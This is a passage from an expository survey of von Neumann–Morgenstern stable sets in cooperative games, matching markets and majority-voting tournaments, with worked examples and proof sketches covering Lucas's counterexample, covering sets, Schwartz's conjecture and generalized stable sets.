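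In *Lucas' Counter Example Revisited*, Diamantoudi and Xue (2005) restate Lucas's division of the imputations. It splits the rest of B into a part that the core dominates and a part, called F, that must be treated separately.

Although the three regions form a circle, no imputations within them form a cycle, because each imputation gives player 7 a larger share than the one it dominates. The failure therefore resembles Yablo's paradox more than a three-cycle. If shares had to be whole numbers of cents, the three regions would contain finitely many imputations with no cycle among them, so taken by themselves they would have exactly one stable set.

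### Could such a game arise in an economy?

The game breaks a usual assumption of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, that separate coalitions never lose by merging. Here {1, 2} and {3, 4} can secure 1 each, but {1, 2, 3, 4} has value 0. We can fix this by raising each coalition's value to the most its members could secure by splitting up. This doesn't change which imputations dominate which, because if a merged coalition can secure its share of an imputation that all its members prefer, at least one of its separate parts can secure its own share. The corrected game therefore has no stable set either.

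Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, asked whether such games could arise from ordinary trade or were only mathematical curiosities. They proved that any game with a core has exactly the same stable sets as some market with money and continuous, concave utility functions. Lucas's game therefore corresponds to a market with ten traders and ten goods, plus money, that has no stable set. Shapley and Shubik called their findings "bad news" because nothing outward distinguishes such markets from well-behaved ones.

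They also describe the game as a production economy. Each of ten entrepreneurs owns one unit of a different raw material, and eighteen processes turn combinations of materials into the same consumer good. For example, one process makes one unit of the good from materials 1 and 2, and another makes four units from materials 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each process corresponds to a coalition, other than the coalition of all ten, that has a positive value. Such an economy is possible, but the example doesn't show how common this structure is in real economies.

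The same theorem covers Lucas's eight-player game with no symmetric stable set, because that game also has a core. Shapley and Shubik describe it as very similar to the ten-player game, except that it has infinitely many stable sets. They also mention a twenty-player game of Shapley's in which the core is a straight line and every stable set consists of the core and infinitely many separate closed sets.

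In all these games one could still use the core as a solution. But *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* (1982), by William Lucas and Mohamed Rabie, shows that some games with 14 or more players have neither a stable set nor a non-empty core.

### Games that do have stable sets

With two players, the set of all imputations is the only stable set, since one player can gain only if the other loses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the three-player games, and Olga Bondareva and two colleagues proved in 1979 that every four-player game has a stable set. Neither these results nor Lucas's example covers games with five to nine players.

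In a simple game, every coalition either wins or loses. Such games, which include many voting systems, have stable sets for any number of players, even when their cores are empty. For any minimal winning coalition S, the divisions that give the whole payoff to S form a stable set. If one of these divisions dominated another, the players who gained would have to form a winning coalition within S. Because S is minimal, that coalition would be S itself, but its members cannot all gain when their total is fixed. Any other division gives S less than the whole payoff, so some division in the set gives every member of S more.

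A cooperative game is convex if a player always adds at least as much value by joining a coalition as by joining any smaller coalition inside it. In 1971 Shapley proved that the core of a convex game is its only stable set.

For any imputation y outside the core, the proof constructs a core imputation x that dominates it. Let S be a coalition with the largest average shortfall per member, (v(S) − y(S))/|S|, where y(S) is the total that S gets in y. In x, each member of S gets that much more than in y, so S gets exactly v(S) in total. The proof then adds the other players one at a time, giving each the amount by which they increase the value of the coalition so far.

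Every member of S prefers x to y, so x dominates y through S. To see that x is in the core, take any coalition R. The members of R in S together get at least what they could secure on their own, because otherwise they would have had a larger average shortfall than S. Each other member of R gets what they add to the coalition of S and everyone added earlier. By convexity, this is at least what they would add to the part of that coalition in R. R therefore gets at least v(R) in total.

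Ray and Vohra give a three-player example in which a single player can secure 0, any two can secure 3, and all three can secure 6. Its core consists of the imputations in which nobody gets more than 3. At (1, 1, 4), players 1 and 2 together get 2, which is 1 less than they can secure. If they gain that 1 from player 3 and split it equally, the result is (1.5, 1.5, 3), which is in the core.

Convexity is a strong requirement. The earlier market with one buyer and two sellers, whose core is not stable, does not meet it. This is because the second seller adds 1 when joining the buyer alone but nothing when the first seller has already joined.

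### One firm, one worker

In a one-to-one matching market, each firm hires at most one worker, each worker takes at most one job, and both sides rank their possible partners without ties. There are no side payments. The alternatives are matchings. One matching dominates another if some group of firms and workers are matched among themselves in the first and all prefer it to the second. Such a group always contains a firm and a worker matched with each other in the dominating matching, so it is enough to look at pairs.

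Gale and Shapley's theorem implies that the core of such a market is never empty, but the core need not be a stable set. Lars Ehlers showed in 2007 that a stable set can contain matchings outside the core. He also showed that it shares much of the core's structure, in that its matchings can be ordered by how well they serve the firms, and the workers' order is the reverse. In 2010 Jun Wako proved that every one-to-one market has exactly one stable set and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding it.

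Lucero Quevedo, Manasero and colleagues (2026), in *A characterization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern stable set in matching markets*, describe the stable set as the core of a smaller market. They form this market by ruling out certain firm–worker pairs and leaving all other rankings unchanged. The method never removes a pair that appears in a core matching, so the stable set contains the original core and may include other matchings.

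Their example, adapted from Wako, has four firms and four workers, whose rankings run from best to worst:

| Firm | Ranking of workers | Worker | Ranking of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | w₂, w₄, w₁, w₃ | w₁ | f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄ |
| f₂ | w₃, w₁, w₂, w₄ | w₂ | f₂, f₄, f₃, f₁ |
| f₃ | w₃, w₂, w₁, w₄ | w₃ | f₄, f₂, f₃, f₁ |
| f₄ | w₄, w₂, w₃, w₁ | w₄ | f₃, f₁, f₄, f₂ |

The stable set has five members, three of which form the core:

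| Matching | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | w₄ | w₃ | w₁ | w₂ | Yes |
| M₂ | w₁ | w₃ | w₄ | w₂ | Yes |
| M₃ | w₁ | w₂ | w₄ | w₃ | Yes |
| M₄ | w₄ | w₂ | w₁ | w₃ | No |
| M₅ | w₂ | w₃ | w₁ | w₄ | No |

M₄ is outside the core because f₂ and w₁ prefer each other to their partners. They are the only such pair in M₄, and the only such pair in M₅ is f₃ and w₂. No core matching contains either pair, so no core matching dominates M₄ or M₅. None of the five matchings contains either pair, so none of the five dominates another.

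Every other matching faces an objection from a pair matched in one of the five. For example, if f₁ hires w₂, f₂ hires w₁, f₃ hires w₄ and f₄ hires w₃, then f₄ and w₂ prefer each other to their partners, and M₁ matches them. Checking the remaining matchings, including those that leave someone unmatched, confirms that the set is externally stable.

Lucero Quevedo and colleagues find the two objecting pairs by different procedures. They find the first, f₂ and w₁, with an algorithm that Robert Irving and Paul Leather designed for moving between core matchings. The algorithm identifies this pair because f₂ ranks w₁ below its best core partner, w₃, and above its worst, w₂, while w₁ has a core partner it prefers to f₂.

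The second procedure, due to Onur Kesten, follows Gale and Shapley's method step by step. Each firm proposes to its favourite worker, each worker provisionally keeps the best offer so far, and rejected firms propose again. Here w₃ rejects f₃, which then proposes to w₂. w₂ drops f₁, which proposes to w₄, who drops f₄. Then f₄ proposes to w₂, who drops f₃. Because w₂ temporarily held f₃'s offer, f₁ and f₄ lost their first choices. If f₃ skips w₂, the method produces M₅ instead of M₁.

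Removing both pairs leaves a market whose core is exactly the five matchings. The additional matchings do not benefit everyone. In M₅, f₁ and f₄ do better than in M₁, but w₂ and w₄ do worse. Also, f₃ and w₂ still want to leave M₅ together. The set excludes the resulting matching because a matching in the set dominates it. Lucero Quevedo and colleagues also show that any matching outside the core can reach one inside it in at most three steps of dominance.

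### Roommates

If anyone can pair up with anyone else, a stable set may not exist. Ray and Vohra give an example with three people, two of whom can share a room. Person 1 prefers person 2 to person 3, person 2 prefers person 3 to person 1, and person 3 prefers person 1 to person 2. All three would rather have a roommate than live alone.

If 1 and 2 share, then 2 and 3 both gain by sharing instead, because 2 gets a preferred roommate and 3 is no longer alone. Next, 3 and 1 gain by sharing, and then 1 and 2 do. The three pairings therefore form a three-cycle. The only other outcome, in which everyone lives alone, dominates none of them, so there is no stable set.

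A two-sided market can't contain a ring with an odd number of people in which each prefers the next to the previous one as a partner. Firms and workers must alternate around any such ring, so their total number is even.

The lack of side payments also matters. In Ray and Vohra's example, the person who has the preferred roommate gets 3 and the other gets 2, so each pair gets 5 in total. If the pair could divide the 5 freely, this would be the three-person majority game with larger payoffs, which has many stable sets. The example therefore did not help find a counterexample with side payments.

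### Firms that hire teams

When firms hire several workers and can negotiate pay, the core may be empty because workers can be more productive together than separately. Karmokar and Mishra show that a stable set nevertheless exists whenever exactly one matching is efficient, meaning that it produces the largest total surplus. (A team's surplus is its value to the firm minus what the work costs the workers.)

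In their model, an outcome specifies who works where and how each firm shares its surplus with its workers. Nobody may end up worse off than they would be alone, and firms cannot transfer money to one another. One outcome dominates another if some firm and the team it has in the first outcome are all at least as well off as in the second, and at least one of them is better off. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition, by contrast, requires every member of the coalition to gain.

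Karmokar and Mishra prove that all outcomes with the efficient matching together form a stable set. These outcomes differ only in how each firm and its team share a fixed surplus, so a firm and its team cannot both gain by moving from one outcome to another.

External stability holds because, in any outcome with an inefficient matching, the payoffs add up to less than the surplus of the efficient matching. So at least one firm and its efficient team of workers could together produce more than they now receive, and they can share the difference so that they all gain. The argument makes no assumption about whether workers are complements or substitutes, so it also works when the core is empty.

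Suppose there are three firms and three workers. The first firm needs workers 1 and 2, the second needs workers 2 and 3, and the third needs workers 3 and 1. The first firm's team produces 1.1, the other two produce 1 each, and no other team produces anything positive. In the only efficient matching, the first firm hires workers 1 and 2. No division of the 1.1 is in the core, because worker 2 would need a wage of at least 1 not to join the second firm, and worker 1 would need at least 1 not to join the third, which together is more than the 1.1 available. The stable set consists of all divisions of the 1.1 among the first firm and workers 1 and 2.

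If all three teams produce 1, as in Karmokar and Mishra's example, there are three efficient matchings and no stable set. Any two teams have one worker in common. An outcome with one team dominates an outcome with the other if it pays the common worker at least as much, unless that worker gets the whole surplus of 1 in both outcomes. A set of outcomes that uses only one team is not stable, because it does not dominate the outcome in which another team gives everything to the common worker. A set that uses two teams can be internally stable only if both give everything to their common worker. The other two workers then get nothing, so the set does not dominate the outcome in which the third team pays each of them ½.

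This failure depends on the weaker definition of dominance, under which an indifferent worker will still join a new team. Under that definition, (½, ½, 0) and (½, 0, ½) would dominate each other in the three-person majority game, so its symmetric solution would not be stable.

For any fixed costs to the workers, the efficient matching is unique for almost every choice of the firms' valuations. But the theorem does not show that the stable set is unique. Karmokar and Mishra obtain uniqueness by requiring that, for each matching in the set, the set also include the outcome in which that matching's workers get none of the surplus. If no firm has two possible teams that produce the same surplus, a stable set with this property exists only when the efficient matching is unique, and then it consists of all the efficient outcomes. Such a set determines who works where but allows any division of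 the surplus between a firm and its workers. Without the requirement, and with several efficient matchings, a stable set can consist entirely of inefficient outcomes, as in Karmokar and Mishra's example with an empty core.

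## What happens when majority voting supplies the relation?

If no two alternatives tie, majority voting has a stable set exactly when one alternative beats all the others. The definition is therefore no help when majority voting produces no winner. Social choice theorists kept the two stability conditions but applied them to relations other than majority dominance.

### From rankings to cycles

Suppose each voter ranks the alternatives from best to worst without ties, and let x dominate y if more than half the voters rank x above y. Three voters are enough to produce the Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet:

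| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b |

Voters 1 and 3 rank a above b, voters 1 and 2 rank b above c, and voters 2 and 3 rank c above a. Then a dominates b, b dominates c, and c dominates a, so there is no stable set. Each voter's ranking is transitive, but a different majority decides each comparison.

Majority voting can produce far more complicated relations than this. In 1953 David McGarvey proved that every tournament can arise from some collection of voters' rankings. Any x can be made to dominate any y by adding two voters. The first ranks x, then y, then the other alternatives in any order. The second ranks those other alternatives in the reverse order, then x, then y. The two voters agree that x is better than y and disagree about every other pair, so they affect only that one comparison. Adding two such voters for each instance of dominance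 produces the whole relation.

The same method works when some pairs are tied, so majority voting can produce any finite relation in which no two alternatives dominate each other. For example, 258 voters could produce the earlier relation that has 43 alternatives, 129 instances of dominance and no stable set.

### Elections without ties

If the number of voters is odd, no two alternatives can tie, so dominance is a tournament. An internally stable set then has at most one member, because one of any two alternatives dominates the other. The empty set dominates nothing, so it is not externally stable. A stable set therefore exists exactly when one alternative, called a Condorcet winner, dominates all the others, and the set contains only that alternative.

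A Condorcet winner is also the only member of the core, so any stable set in a tournament is identical to the core.

If a coin toss decided every pairwise contest among n alternatives, each alternative would have a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ probability of winning all its contests. At most one can do so, so the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is n/2ⁿ⁻¹. That is 75 per cent with three alternatives but only about 2 per cent with ten. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that Condorcet winners are likely to exist in practice, but a voting rule also has to work when there isn't one.

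### Elections with ties

Ties allow a stable set to have more than one member. Suppose four voters have the rankings

a b c d, b c d a, c d a b and d a b c.

Alternative a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each by three votes to one. The other two pairs, a and c, and b and d, are tied. Dominance is therefore a four-cycle, so {a, c} and {b, d} are both stable, although the core is empty.

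Lahiri (2004), in *Stable Sets of Weak Tournaments*, suggests thinking of a stable set as an elected committee. Internal stability means that no majority prefers one member to another, so no member always has to give way to a more popular one when they disagree. External stability means that every excluded candidate has lost to someone on the committee. In the example, both {a, c} and {b, d} are stable.

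With at most four alternatives, the only possible odd cycle is a three-cycle, so by Richardson's theorem a stable set exists whenever there is no three-cycle. With five alternatives, this is no longer true. Take four voters with the rankings

a b c d e, b c d e a, d e a b c and e c a d b.

Alternative a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, d beats e, and e beats a, each by three votes to one. The other five pairs are tied, so the dominance relation is a five-cycle and has no stable set.

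Lahiri also shows that every non-empty subset of the alternatives has exactly one stable set if and only if majority dominance is acyclic. We already know that an acyclic relation has a unique stable set. For the converse, suppose there is a cycle and take a shortest one. Its members dominate one another only along the cycle, because any other dominance would create a shorter cycle. The subset consisting of these members therefore has no stable set if their number is odd and two if it is even.

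### Which voting rules guarantee a stable set?

A voting rule can prevent cycles by requiring more than a bare majority. In general, a rule specifies which coalitions of voters win, and x dominates y if every member of some winning coalition prefers x to y. A winning coalition still wins if more voters join it. A veto player is a voter who belongs to every winning coalition. If there is none, the rule's Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them.

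For three voters and majority rule, the Nakamura number is 3, because any two pairs of voters share a member but all three pairs do not. If four voters need three votes to win, each winning coalition leaves out at most one voter, so it takes four coalitions to have no voter in common. In general, if q of n voters are needed, with q less than n, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q) rounded up. For simple majority rule with three or more voters, it is 3 except when there are four voters.

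Muto (1984), in *Stable Sets for Simple Games with Ordinal Preferences*, proved that a rule gives exactly one stable set for every possible combination of preferences if and only if

- there is a veto player, or
- the Nakamura number is greater than the number of alternatives.

Kenjiro Nakamura had already shown that the same condition guarantees a non-empty core.

To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose k alternatives form a cycle, with a winning coalition supporting each step. A voter who belonged to all k coalitions would prefer each alternative to the next all the way round, which is impossible for a transitive ranking. The coalitions therefore have no common member, so there is no veto player and the Nakamura number is at most k, which is at most the number of alternatives. If Muto's condition holds, there can be no cycle, so the stable set is unique.

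Suppose the condition fails, and let k be the Nakamura number. Take k winning coalitions with no common member, and assign one to each step of a cycle of k alternatives. Every voter is missing from at least one of these coalitions, so each voter can rank the alternatives in the order of the cycle, cut at a step whose coalition excludes that voter. Everyone ranks any remaining alternatives below those in the cycle. All members of each coalition then support its step, and any other dominance within the cycle would create a shorter cycle, which is impossible because k is the Nakamura number. There is therefore no stable set if k is odd, and there are two if k is even.

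Assuming that a coalition and the voters outside it never both win, Muto also found that the only other rules that always give at least one stable set are those whose Nakamura number is even and equals the number of alternatives. With four voters and a threshold of three votes, there is therefore always exactly one stable set for up to three alternatives, and at least one for four. For five or more there may be none, as the five-cycle above illustrates.

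These guarantees are hard to obtain when there are many alternatives. Without a veto player, the Nakamura number is at most the number of voters, so if there are at least as many alternatives as voters, only a rule with a veto player can guarantee a unique stable set. A higher threshold also leaves more pairs in which neither alternative dominates the other, so a stable set may exclude very little. Under a unanimity rule, it excludes only the alternatives that everyone ranks below some other alternative.

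### Can a stable set contain an alternative that everyone ranks below another?

Three voters have the rankings

a b c d, d a b c and c d a b.

All three voters rank a above b. By two votes to one, b beats c, c beats d, d beats a, a beats c and d beats b. Majority dominance therefore contains the cycle a, b, c, d, which includes b even though every voter prefers a to b.

This is a problem for any procedure that simply moves from one alternative to another that beats it. If the voters don't look ahead, a majority would replace a with d, then d with c, and then c with b, which all of them consider worse than a.

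A majority stable set V never contains an alternative if everyone prefers some other alternative to it. Suppose everyone prefers x to y, and y belongs to V. Then x dominates y, so by internal stability x is outside V. By external stability, some z in V dominates x. A majority prefers z to x, and everyone in that majority also prefers x to y, so they all prefer z to y. Then z dominates y, and both belong to V, which contradicts internal stability.

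The proof uses both conditions and the transitivity of each voter's ranking. The result is no practical help here, because the relation is a tournament with no Condorcet winner and so has no stable set. A more useful solution would exist for every tournament and still exclude b.

### Covering

In a tournament, x covers y if x dominates y and everything that y dominates. This gives a stronger reason to reject y than dominance alone, since x does at least as well as y against every other alternative. The uncovered set consists of the alternatives that no other alternative covers.

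The four alternatives in the example dominate the following:

| Alternative | Dominates |
|---|---|
| a | b, c |
| b | c |
| c | d |
| d | a, b |

a covers b because it dominates both b and c, and c is the only alternative b dominates. Nothing covers a, because only d dominates a, and d does not dominate c. Nothing covers c, because only a and b dominate c, and neither dominates d. Nothing covers d, because only c dominates d, and c does not dominate a or b. The uncovered set is therefore {a, c, d}.

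More generally, if everyone prefers x to y, then x covers y, because any majority that prefers y to some z also prefers x to z, by the reasoning in the proof above. So y is not in the uncovered set.

The uncovered set is also the unique stable set of the covering relation. Covering is transitive, because if x covers y and y covers z, then x dominates everything that y dominates, including z and everything z dominates. Each covered alternative therefore has an uncovered alternative that covers it. So the uncovered set, which is the core of the covering relation, is externally stable, and an externally stable core is always the only stable set.

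Lahiri derives this from the more general result that the core is the unique stable set of every non-empty subset of alternatives exactly when dominance is transitive. The result also applies when there are ties, in which case covering has two versions. Nicholas Miller's 1980 version compares what two alternatives dominate. In Donald Gillies's 1959 version, x covers y if x dominates y and everything that dominates x also dominates y. Both relations are transitive. But in the four-voter example with two stable sets, no alternative covers another under either version, so the uncovered set contains all four alternatives.

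Changing the relation guarantees that a stable set exists, but it weakens internal stability. In the uncovered set {a, c, d}, a still beats c, c beats d and d beats a, so whichever is chosen, a majority would prefer another member of the set. The uncovered set narrows the choice from four alternatives to three, and some other method has to choose among them.

### Dutta's minimal covering set

An alternative can owe its place in the uncovered set to one that the set excludes. Consider a tournament on five alternatives:

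| Alternative | Dominates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 5 |
| 3 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1, 4 |

The only covered alternative is 4, which 1 covers, so the uncovered set is {1, 2, 3, 5}. Alternative 2 dominates 3 and 5 but does not cover 3, because 3 dominates 4, which 2 does not dominate. If we delete 4, then 2 covers 3, so 3 was uncovered only because it dominates an alternative that was already rejected.

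In 1988 Bhaskar Dutta removed this dependence by returning to the two stability conditions. No member of a covering set B is covered within B, and every alternative outside B is covered when it alone is added to B. Comparisons with rejected alternatives therefore matter only for the one being tested. Dutta proved that every tournament has a smallest covering set, which is contained in all the others.

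Here the minimal covering set is {1, 2, 5}. These three form a cycle, so none covers another. If we add 3, then 2 covers it, and if we add 4, then 1 covers it. In the earlier example with voters, the minimal covering set is {a, c, d}, the same as the uncovered set.

### Stability relative to a choice rule

Brandt (2008), in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, generalised Dutta's construction to other choice rules. Let S be a rule that selects some of the alternatives from any given set. A set B is stable relative to S if

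B = {x in X : x belongs to S(B ∪ {x})}.

In other words, S selects every member of B from B itself, and it rejects any outside alternative that one adds to B. If S selects the undominated alternatives, this is the original equation V = X ∖ D(V). Other choices of S give different solutions, each consisting of the smallest stable set:

| Rule S | Smallest stable set |
|---|---|
| Select every alternative that dominates at least one other | Top cycle |
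| Select the uncovered set | Minimal covering set |
| Select the Banks set | Minimal extending set |

The top cycle is the smallest non-empty set whose members all dominate everything outside it. In the example with three voters, it contains all four alternatives, even though every voter ranks b below the same other alternative.

The Banks set is based on chains, which are sets of alternatives in which dominance is transitive. An alternative belongs to the Banks set if it is at the top of a chain to which no other alternative can be added, at any position, without breaking transitivity. Brandt introduced the minimal extending set and conjectured that it is always unique.

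One reason to want stability is that it keeps choices consistent when the agenda changes. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, show that stability amounts to requiring that, for any set V inside both B and C, a rule selects V from both exactly when it selects V from their union. Removing rejected alternatives then never changes the selection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets behave the same way, since V is stable in both B and C exactly when it is stable in their union. The uncovered set does not, since deleting 4 from the five-alternative tournament also removes 3 from the uncovered set.

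Brandt, Seedig and colleagues show that this consistency limits how selective a rule can be. Any stable rule selects at least half of the alternatives on average over all tournaments of a given size. They prove that if all of an alternative's contests are reversed, a stable rule must select that alternative in at least one of the two tournaments, the original or the reversed one. Since the reversal pairs up the tournaments, the rule selects each alternative in at least half of them.

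The bipartisan set, another stable solution, reaches this lower limit. It is defined by a game in which two parties each choose an alternative, and the party whose alternative dominates the other's wins. This game has exactly one equilibrium in randomized choices, and the bipartisan set consists of the alternatives it gives positive probability. In the three-voter example, the parties choose a, c and d with probability ⅓ each and never choose b. The minimal covering set, by contrast, almost always contains every alternative in large random tournaments.

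### Schwartz's tournament equilibrium set

Thomas Schwartz proposed a different way to decide which objections count. If x dominates y, the objection from x to y counts only if x would be chosen from among the alternatives that dominate y. A non-empty set is retentive if it contains every alternative whose objection to any member of the set counts.

Schwartz's tournament equilibrium set, introduced in 1990, is the union of all minimal retentive sets, meaning those that contain no smaller retentive set. The definition is recursive, since it uses the tournament equilibrium set to decide what would be chosen from among an alternative's dominators. It is not circular, because no alternative dominates itself and each step therefore concerns a smaller tournament.

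In the three-voter example, the calculation is as follows:

| Alternative | Dominators | Chosen from the dominators |
|---|---|---|
| a | d | d |
| b | a, d | d |
| c | a, b | a |
| d | c | c |

A retentive set that contains a must also contain d, and therefore c, which in turn requires a. So {a, c, d} is retentive and no smaller set is. Any retentive set that contains b must also contain d, and therefore all of {a, c, d}, so b is excluded.

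Schwartz conjectured that every tournament has only one minimal retentive set. If two retentive sets overlap, their overlap is also retentive, so the conjecture amounts to saying that no tournament has two disjoint retentive sets. Later work showed that the conjecture is equivalent to several desirable properties of the tournament equilibrium set, including stability and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that a chosen alternative stays chosen if it wins an additional contest and nothing else changes.

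The conjecture stayed open for more than two decades. In 2013, Brandt, Chudnovsky and colleagues disproved it with a probabilistic argument in *A counterexample to a conjecture of Schwartz*. They showed that some tournament can be split into two parts such that, for every transitive chain in one part, a single alternative in the other dominates all of it. Such a tournament contradicts the conjecture. The proof established that one exists with about 10¹³⁶ alternatives, but did not construct it. The same result refuted Brandt's conjecture about the minimal extending set. According to *Minimal extending sets in tournaments*, that solution still has some of the properties it was defined to have, including that applying it again to the selected set changes nothing.

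*A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets* (Brandt and Seedig, 2013) soon gave an explicit counterexample with only 24 alternatives. It consists of two copies, X and Y, of a twelve-alternative tournament, each divided into a first and second half of six. Each half of Y dominates the corresponding half of X and is dominated by the other half of X. For every alternative in either copy, the tournament equilibrium set of its dominators lies inside the same copy, so X and Y are disjoint retentive sets.

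This example came from a computer search, which found a tournament with 13 alternatives where the tournament equilibrium set excludes one particular alternative both before and after all of that alternative's results are reversed. No stable rule can do that. Removing this alternative leaves the twelve that form each copy. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues report that the conjecture holds for every tournament with up to 14 alternatives, so the smallest counterexample has between 15 and 24. The solution therefore keeps its desirable properties in small elections, but not always in larger ones.

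### Which choices can stable sets explain?

So far the relation has been given and the task has been to find a choice. One can also start from observed choices and ask whether any relation explains them. A choice function records which alternatives a person or group selects from each available set. The usual explanation is that they select the undominated alternatives of some fixed relation. Brandt and Harrenstein recall Amartya Sen's theorem that this explanation works exactly when the choices meet two conditions:

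- An alternative chosen from a set is also chosen from every smaller set that contains it.
- An alternative chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from their union.

Knoblauch (2020), in *Von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set rationalization of choice functions*, asks instead when the selected alternatives could be the stable set of some relation. Knoblauch characterises the choice functions that stable sets can explain if the relation is acyclic and no two alternatives dominate each other. Acyclicity ensures that every available set has exactly one stable set, so the relation always determines a choice.

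Choices from pairs determine this relation. If someone chooses only x from {x, y}, then x dominates y, and if they choose both, neither dominates the other. One can then work out the stable set of every larger set and compare it with what the person actually chooses from that set.

Suppose someone selects a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, and both a and c from {a, c}. Then a dominates b and b dominates c, with no other dominance. This person must select {a, c} from all three alternatives if stable sets explain the choices, but only {a} if undominated alternatives explain them. So each explanation covers some choice functions that the other does not.

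Selecting {a, c} violates Sen's condition on smaller sets, because c is chosen from all three alternatives but not when a is removed. As in the earlier four-element chain, c is acceptable only while a excludes b.

*Rational stability of choice functions* (Peris and Subiza, 2023) proposes a broader notion, r-stability, to connect the two approaches. Every choice function that selects the undominated alternatives of some relation is r-stable. If a choice function selects stable sets, one can obtain an r-stable choice function by selecting from within those sets.

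## Can the definition be repaired?

Several modified definitions give every finite relation a non-empty solution, but each gives up something else. Some apply the two stability conditions to a broader relation than R, and others keep R and weaken the conditions. Three small relations show the differences:

- The chain a R b, b R c has one stable set, {a, c}.
- The four-cycle a R b, b R c, c R d, d R a has two, {a, c} and {b, d}.
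- The earlier example with three voters has none. In it, a dominates b and c, b dominates c, c dominates d, and d dominates a and b. Every voter ranks b below a.

Most of the repairs rely on strong components. A strong component is a top component if nothing outside it dominates any of its members. The search in the proof of Richardson's theorem shows that every finite relation has a top component, and that one can reach a top component from any alternative by repeatedly moving to an alternative that dominates the current one. In the chain, the only top component is {a}. In the four-cycle and the voting example, all four alternatives form a single strong component, which is therefore the top component.

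### Generalized stable sets

Say that x reaches y if a chain of dominance leads from x to y, or in other words if the transitive closure of R holds from x to y. Van Deemen (1991), in *A note on generalized stable sets*, replaces R with this closure. A set V is a generalized stable set if

- no member of V reaches another member, and
- for every alternative outside V, some member of V reaches it.

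Each of these sets consists of exactly one member from every top component. Nothing outside a top component reaches its members, so V must contain at least one of them. It cannot contain two, because they would reach each other. From any element outside the top components, one can climb to a top component, so that component's chosen member reaches the element and V must exclude it. Every finite relation has a top component, so a generalized stable set always exists. The number of such sets is the product of the sizes of the top components.

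Van Deemen's repair changes the answer in cases where the original definition worked. In the chain, the only generalized stable set is {a}. Under the original definition, c is in the stable set because its only dominator, b, is not. Under the transitive closure, a excludes c by way of b, even though a also excludes b. In any finite acyclic relation, the top components are the undominated alternatives, so the generalized stable set is the core.

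In the voting example, each of the four alternatives is a generalized stable set by itself, including b, which every voter ranks below a. In *The solution of generalized stable sets and its refinement*, Han and van Deemen (2021) name two main shortcomings of the solution. It can include alternatives like b, and it may not discriminate when a cycle runs through all the alternatives, because the generalized stable sets are then all the one-member sets. They propose a refinement, undisturbed generalized stable sets, which discriminates in such cycles and always lies inside the uncovered set. The uncovered set in the voting example is {a, c, d}, so the refinement excludes b.

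Iñarra and Larrea's *Admissible Hierarchic Sets* (2005) describes a procedure by which a generalized stable set might form. Candidates apply to a club one at a time, once each. The club refuses a newcomer if a current member dominates them. Otherwise the newcomer joins, and any members they dominate must leave. In the chain, the result is {a} if a applies last, because b has already kept c out or forced c to leave, and a then removes b. Any other order gives the stable set {a, c}.

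Iñarra and Larrea prove that every stable set and every generalized stable set results from some order of arrival, if no two alternatives dominate each other. In the voting example, the order a, d, c, b leaves only b, through the same majority votes that earlier led short-sighted voters from a to b. The procedure explains how a group could end up with b, but not why the group should be content with b.

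### Extended stable sets

A less drastic change is to let x dominate y whenever some member of x's strong component dominates some member of y's. Andrikopoulos and Sampanis call the stable sets of this relation extended stable sets. The relation contains every pair in R but generally fewer pairs than the transitive closure. In the chain, for example, a still does not dominate c.

The extended stable sets can be found by treating each component as a single alternative, where one component dominates another if some member of the first dominates some member of the second. This relation has no cycles, because components on a cycle could all reach one another and would therefore be one component. The earlier procedure for acyclic relations thus gives a unique stable set of components. An extended stable set contains one member from each component in that set. It cannot contain two members of the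 same component, because they dominate each other under the new relation.

So an extended stable set always exists, and their number is the product of the accepted components' sizes. If the accepted components have three, four and one members, there are twelve extended stable sets, each with three members. If R is acyclic, every component has a single member and the new relation is R itself, so the solution agrees with the original. For the chain, it gives {a, c}.

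The extended definition gives different results from the original on the four-cycle, where the extended stable sets are {a}, {b}, {c} and {d}. The original stable sets each have two members that do not dominate each other, such as a and c. The extended definition excludes this pair because a and c belong to the same component.

The disagreement can also affect alternatives outside the cycle. Take the earlier relation, the four-cycle with c R e and e R f added. Its stable sets are {a, c, f} and {b, d, e}. The extended definition accepts the four-cycle as a component, rejects e and accepts f, so its solutions are {a, f}, {b, f}, {c, f} and {d, f}, none of which contains e. The stable set {b, d, e} can include e because only c dominates e, and b excludes c. Under the new relation, b and d exclude e too, only because they belong to the same component as c.

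In a tournament, extended and generalized stable sets coincide. The extended definition therefore also permits {b} in the voting example.

### The Schwartz set

Thomas Schwartz, whose tournament equilibrium set appeared earlier, proposed another solution that does not require a choice within a top component. A non-empty set is undominated if no alternative outside it dominates any of its members. The Schwartz set is the union of all minimal undominated sets, meaning those that contain no smaller undominated set. The full set X is undominated because nothing lies outside it, so a minimal undominated set always exists when X is finite.

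The minimal undominated sets are exactly the top components. An undominated set contains everything that reaches any of its members, so it contains a whole top component. No smaller part of a top component is undominated, because some other member of the component dominates a member of that part.

The Schwartz set is therefore unique and never empty, and it contains the core. In a tournament, it is the top cycle. Game theorists also developed it independently. According to Andrikopoulos and Sampanis, it is equivalent to Kalai and Schmeidler's admissible set and Shenoy's dynamic solution.

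The Schwartz set can fail to exclude any alternatives. In both the four-cycle and the voting example, it contains all four. It is not internally stable when a top component has more than one member, because those members dominate one another in a cycle. On the chain, the Schwartz set is {a}, which also differs from the stable set.

### M-stable sets

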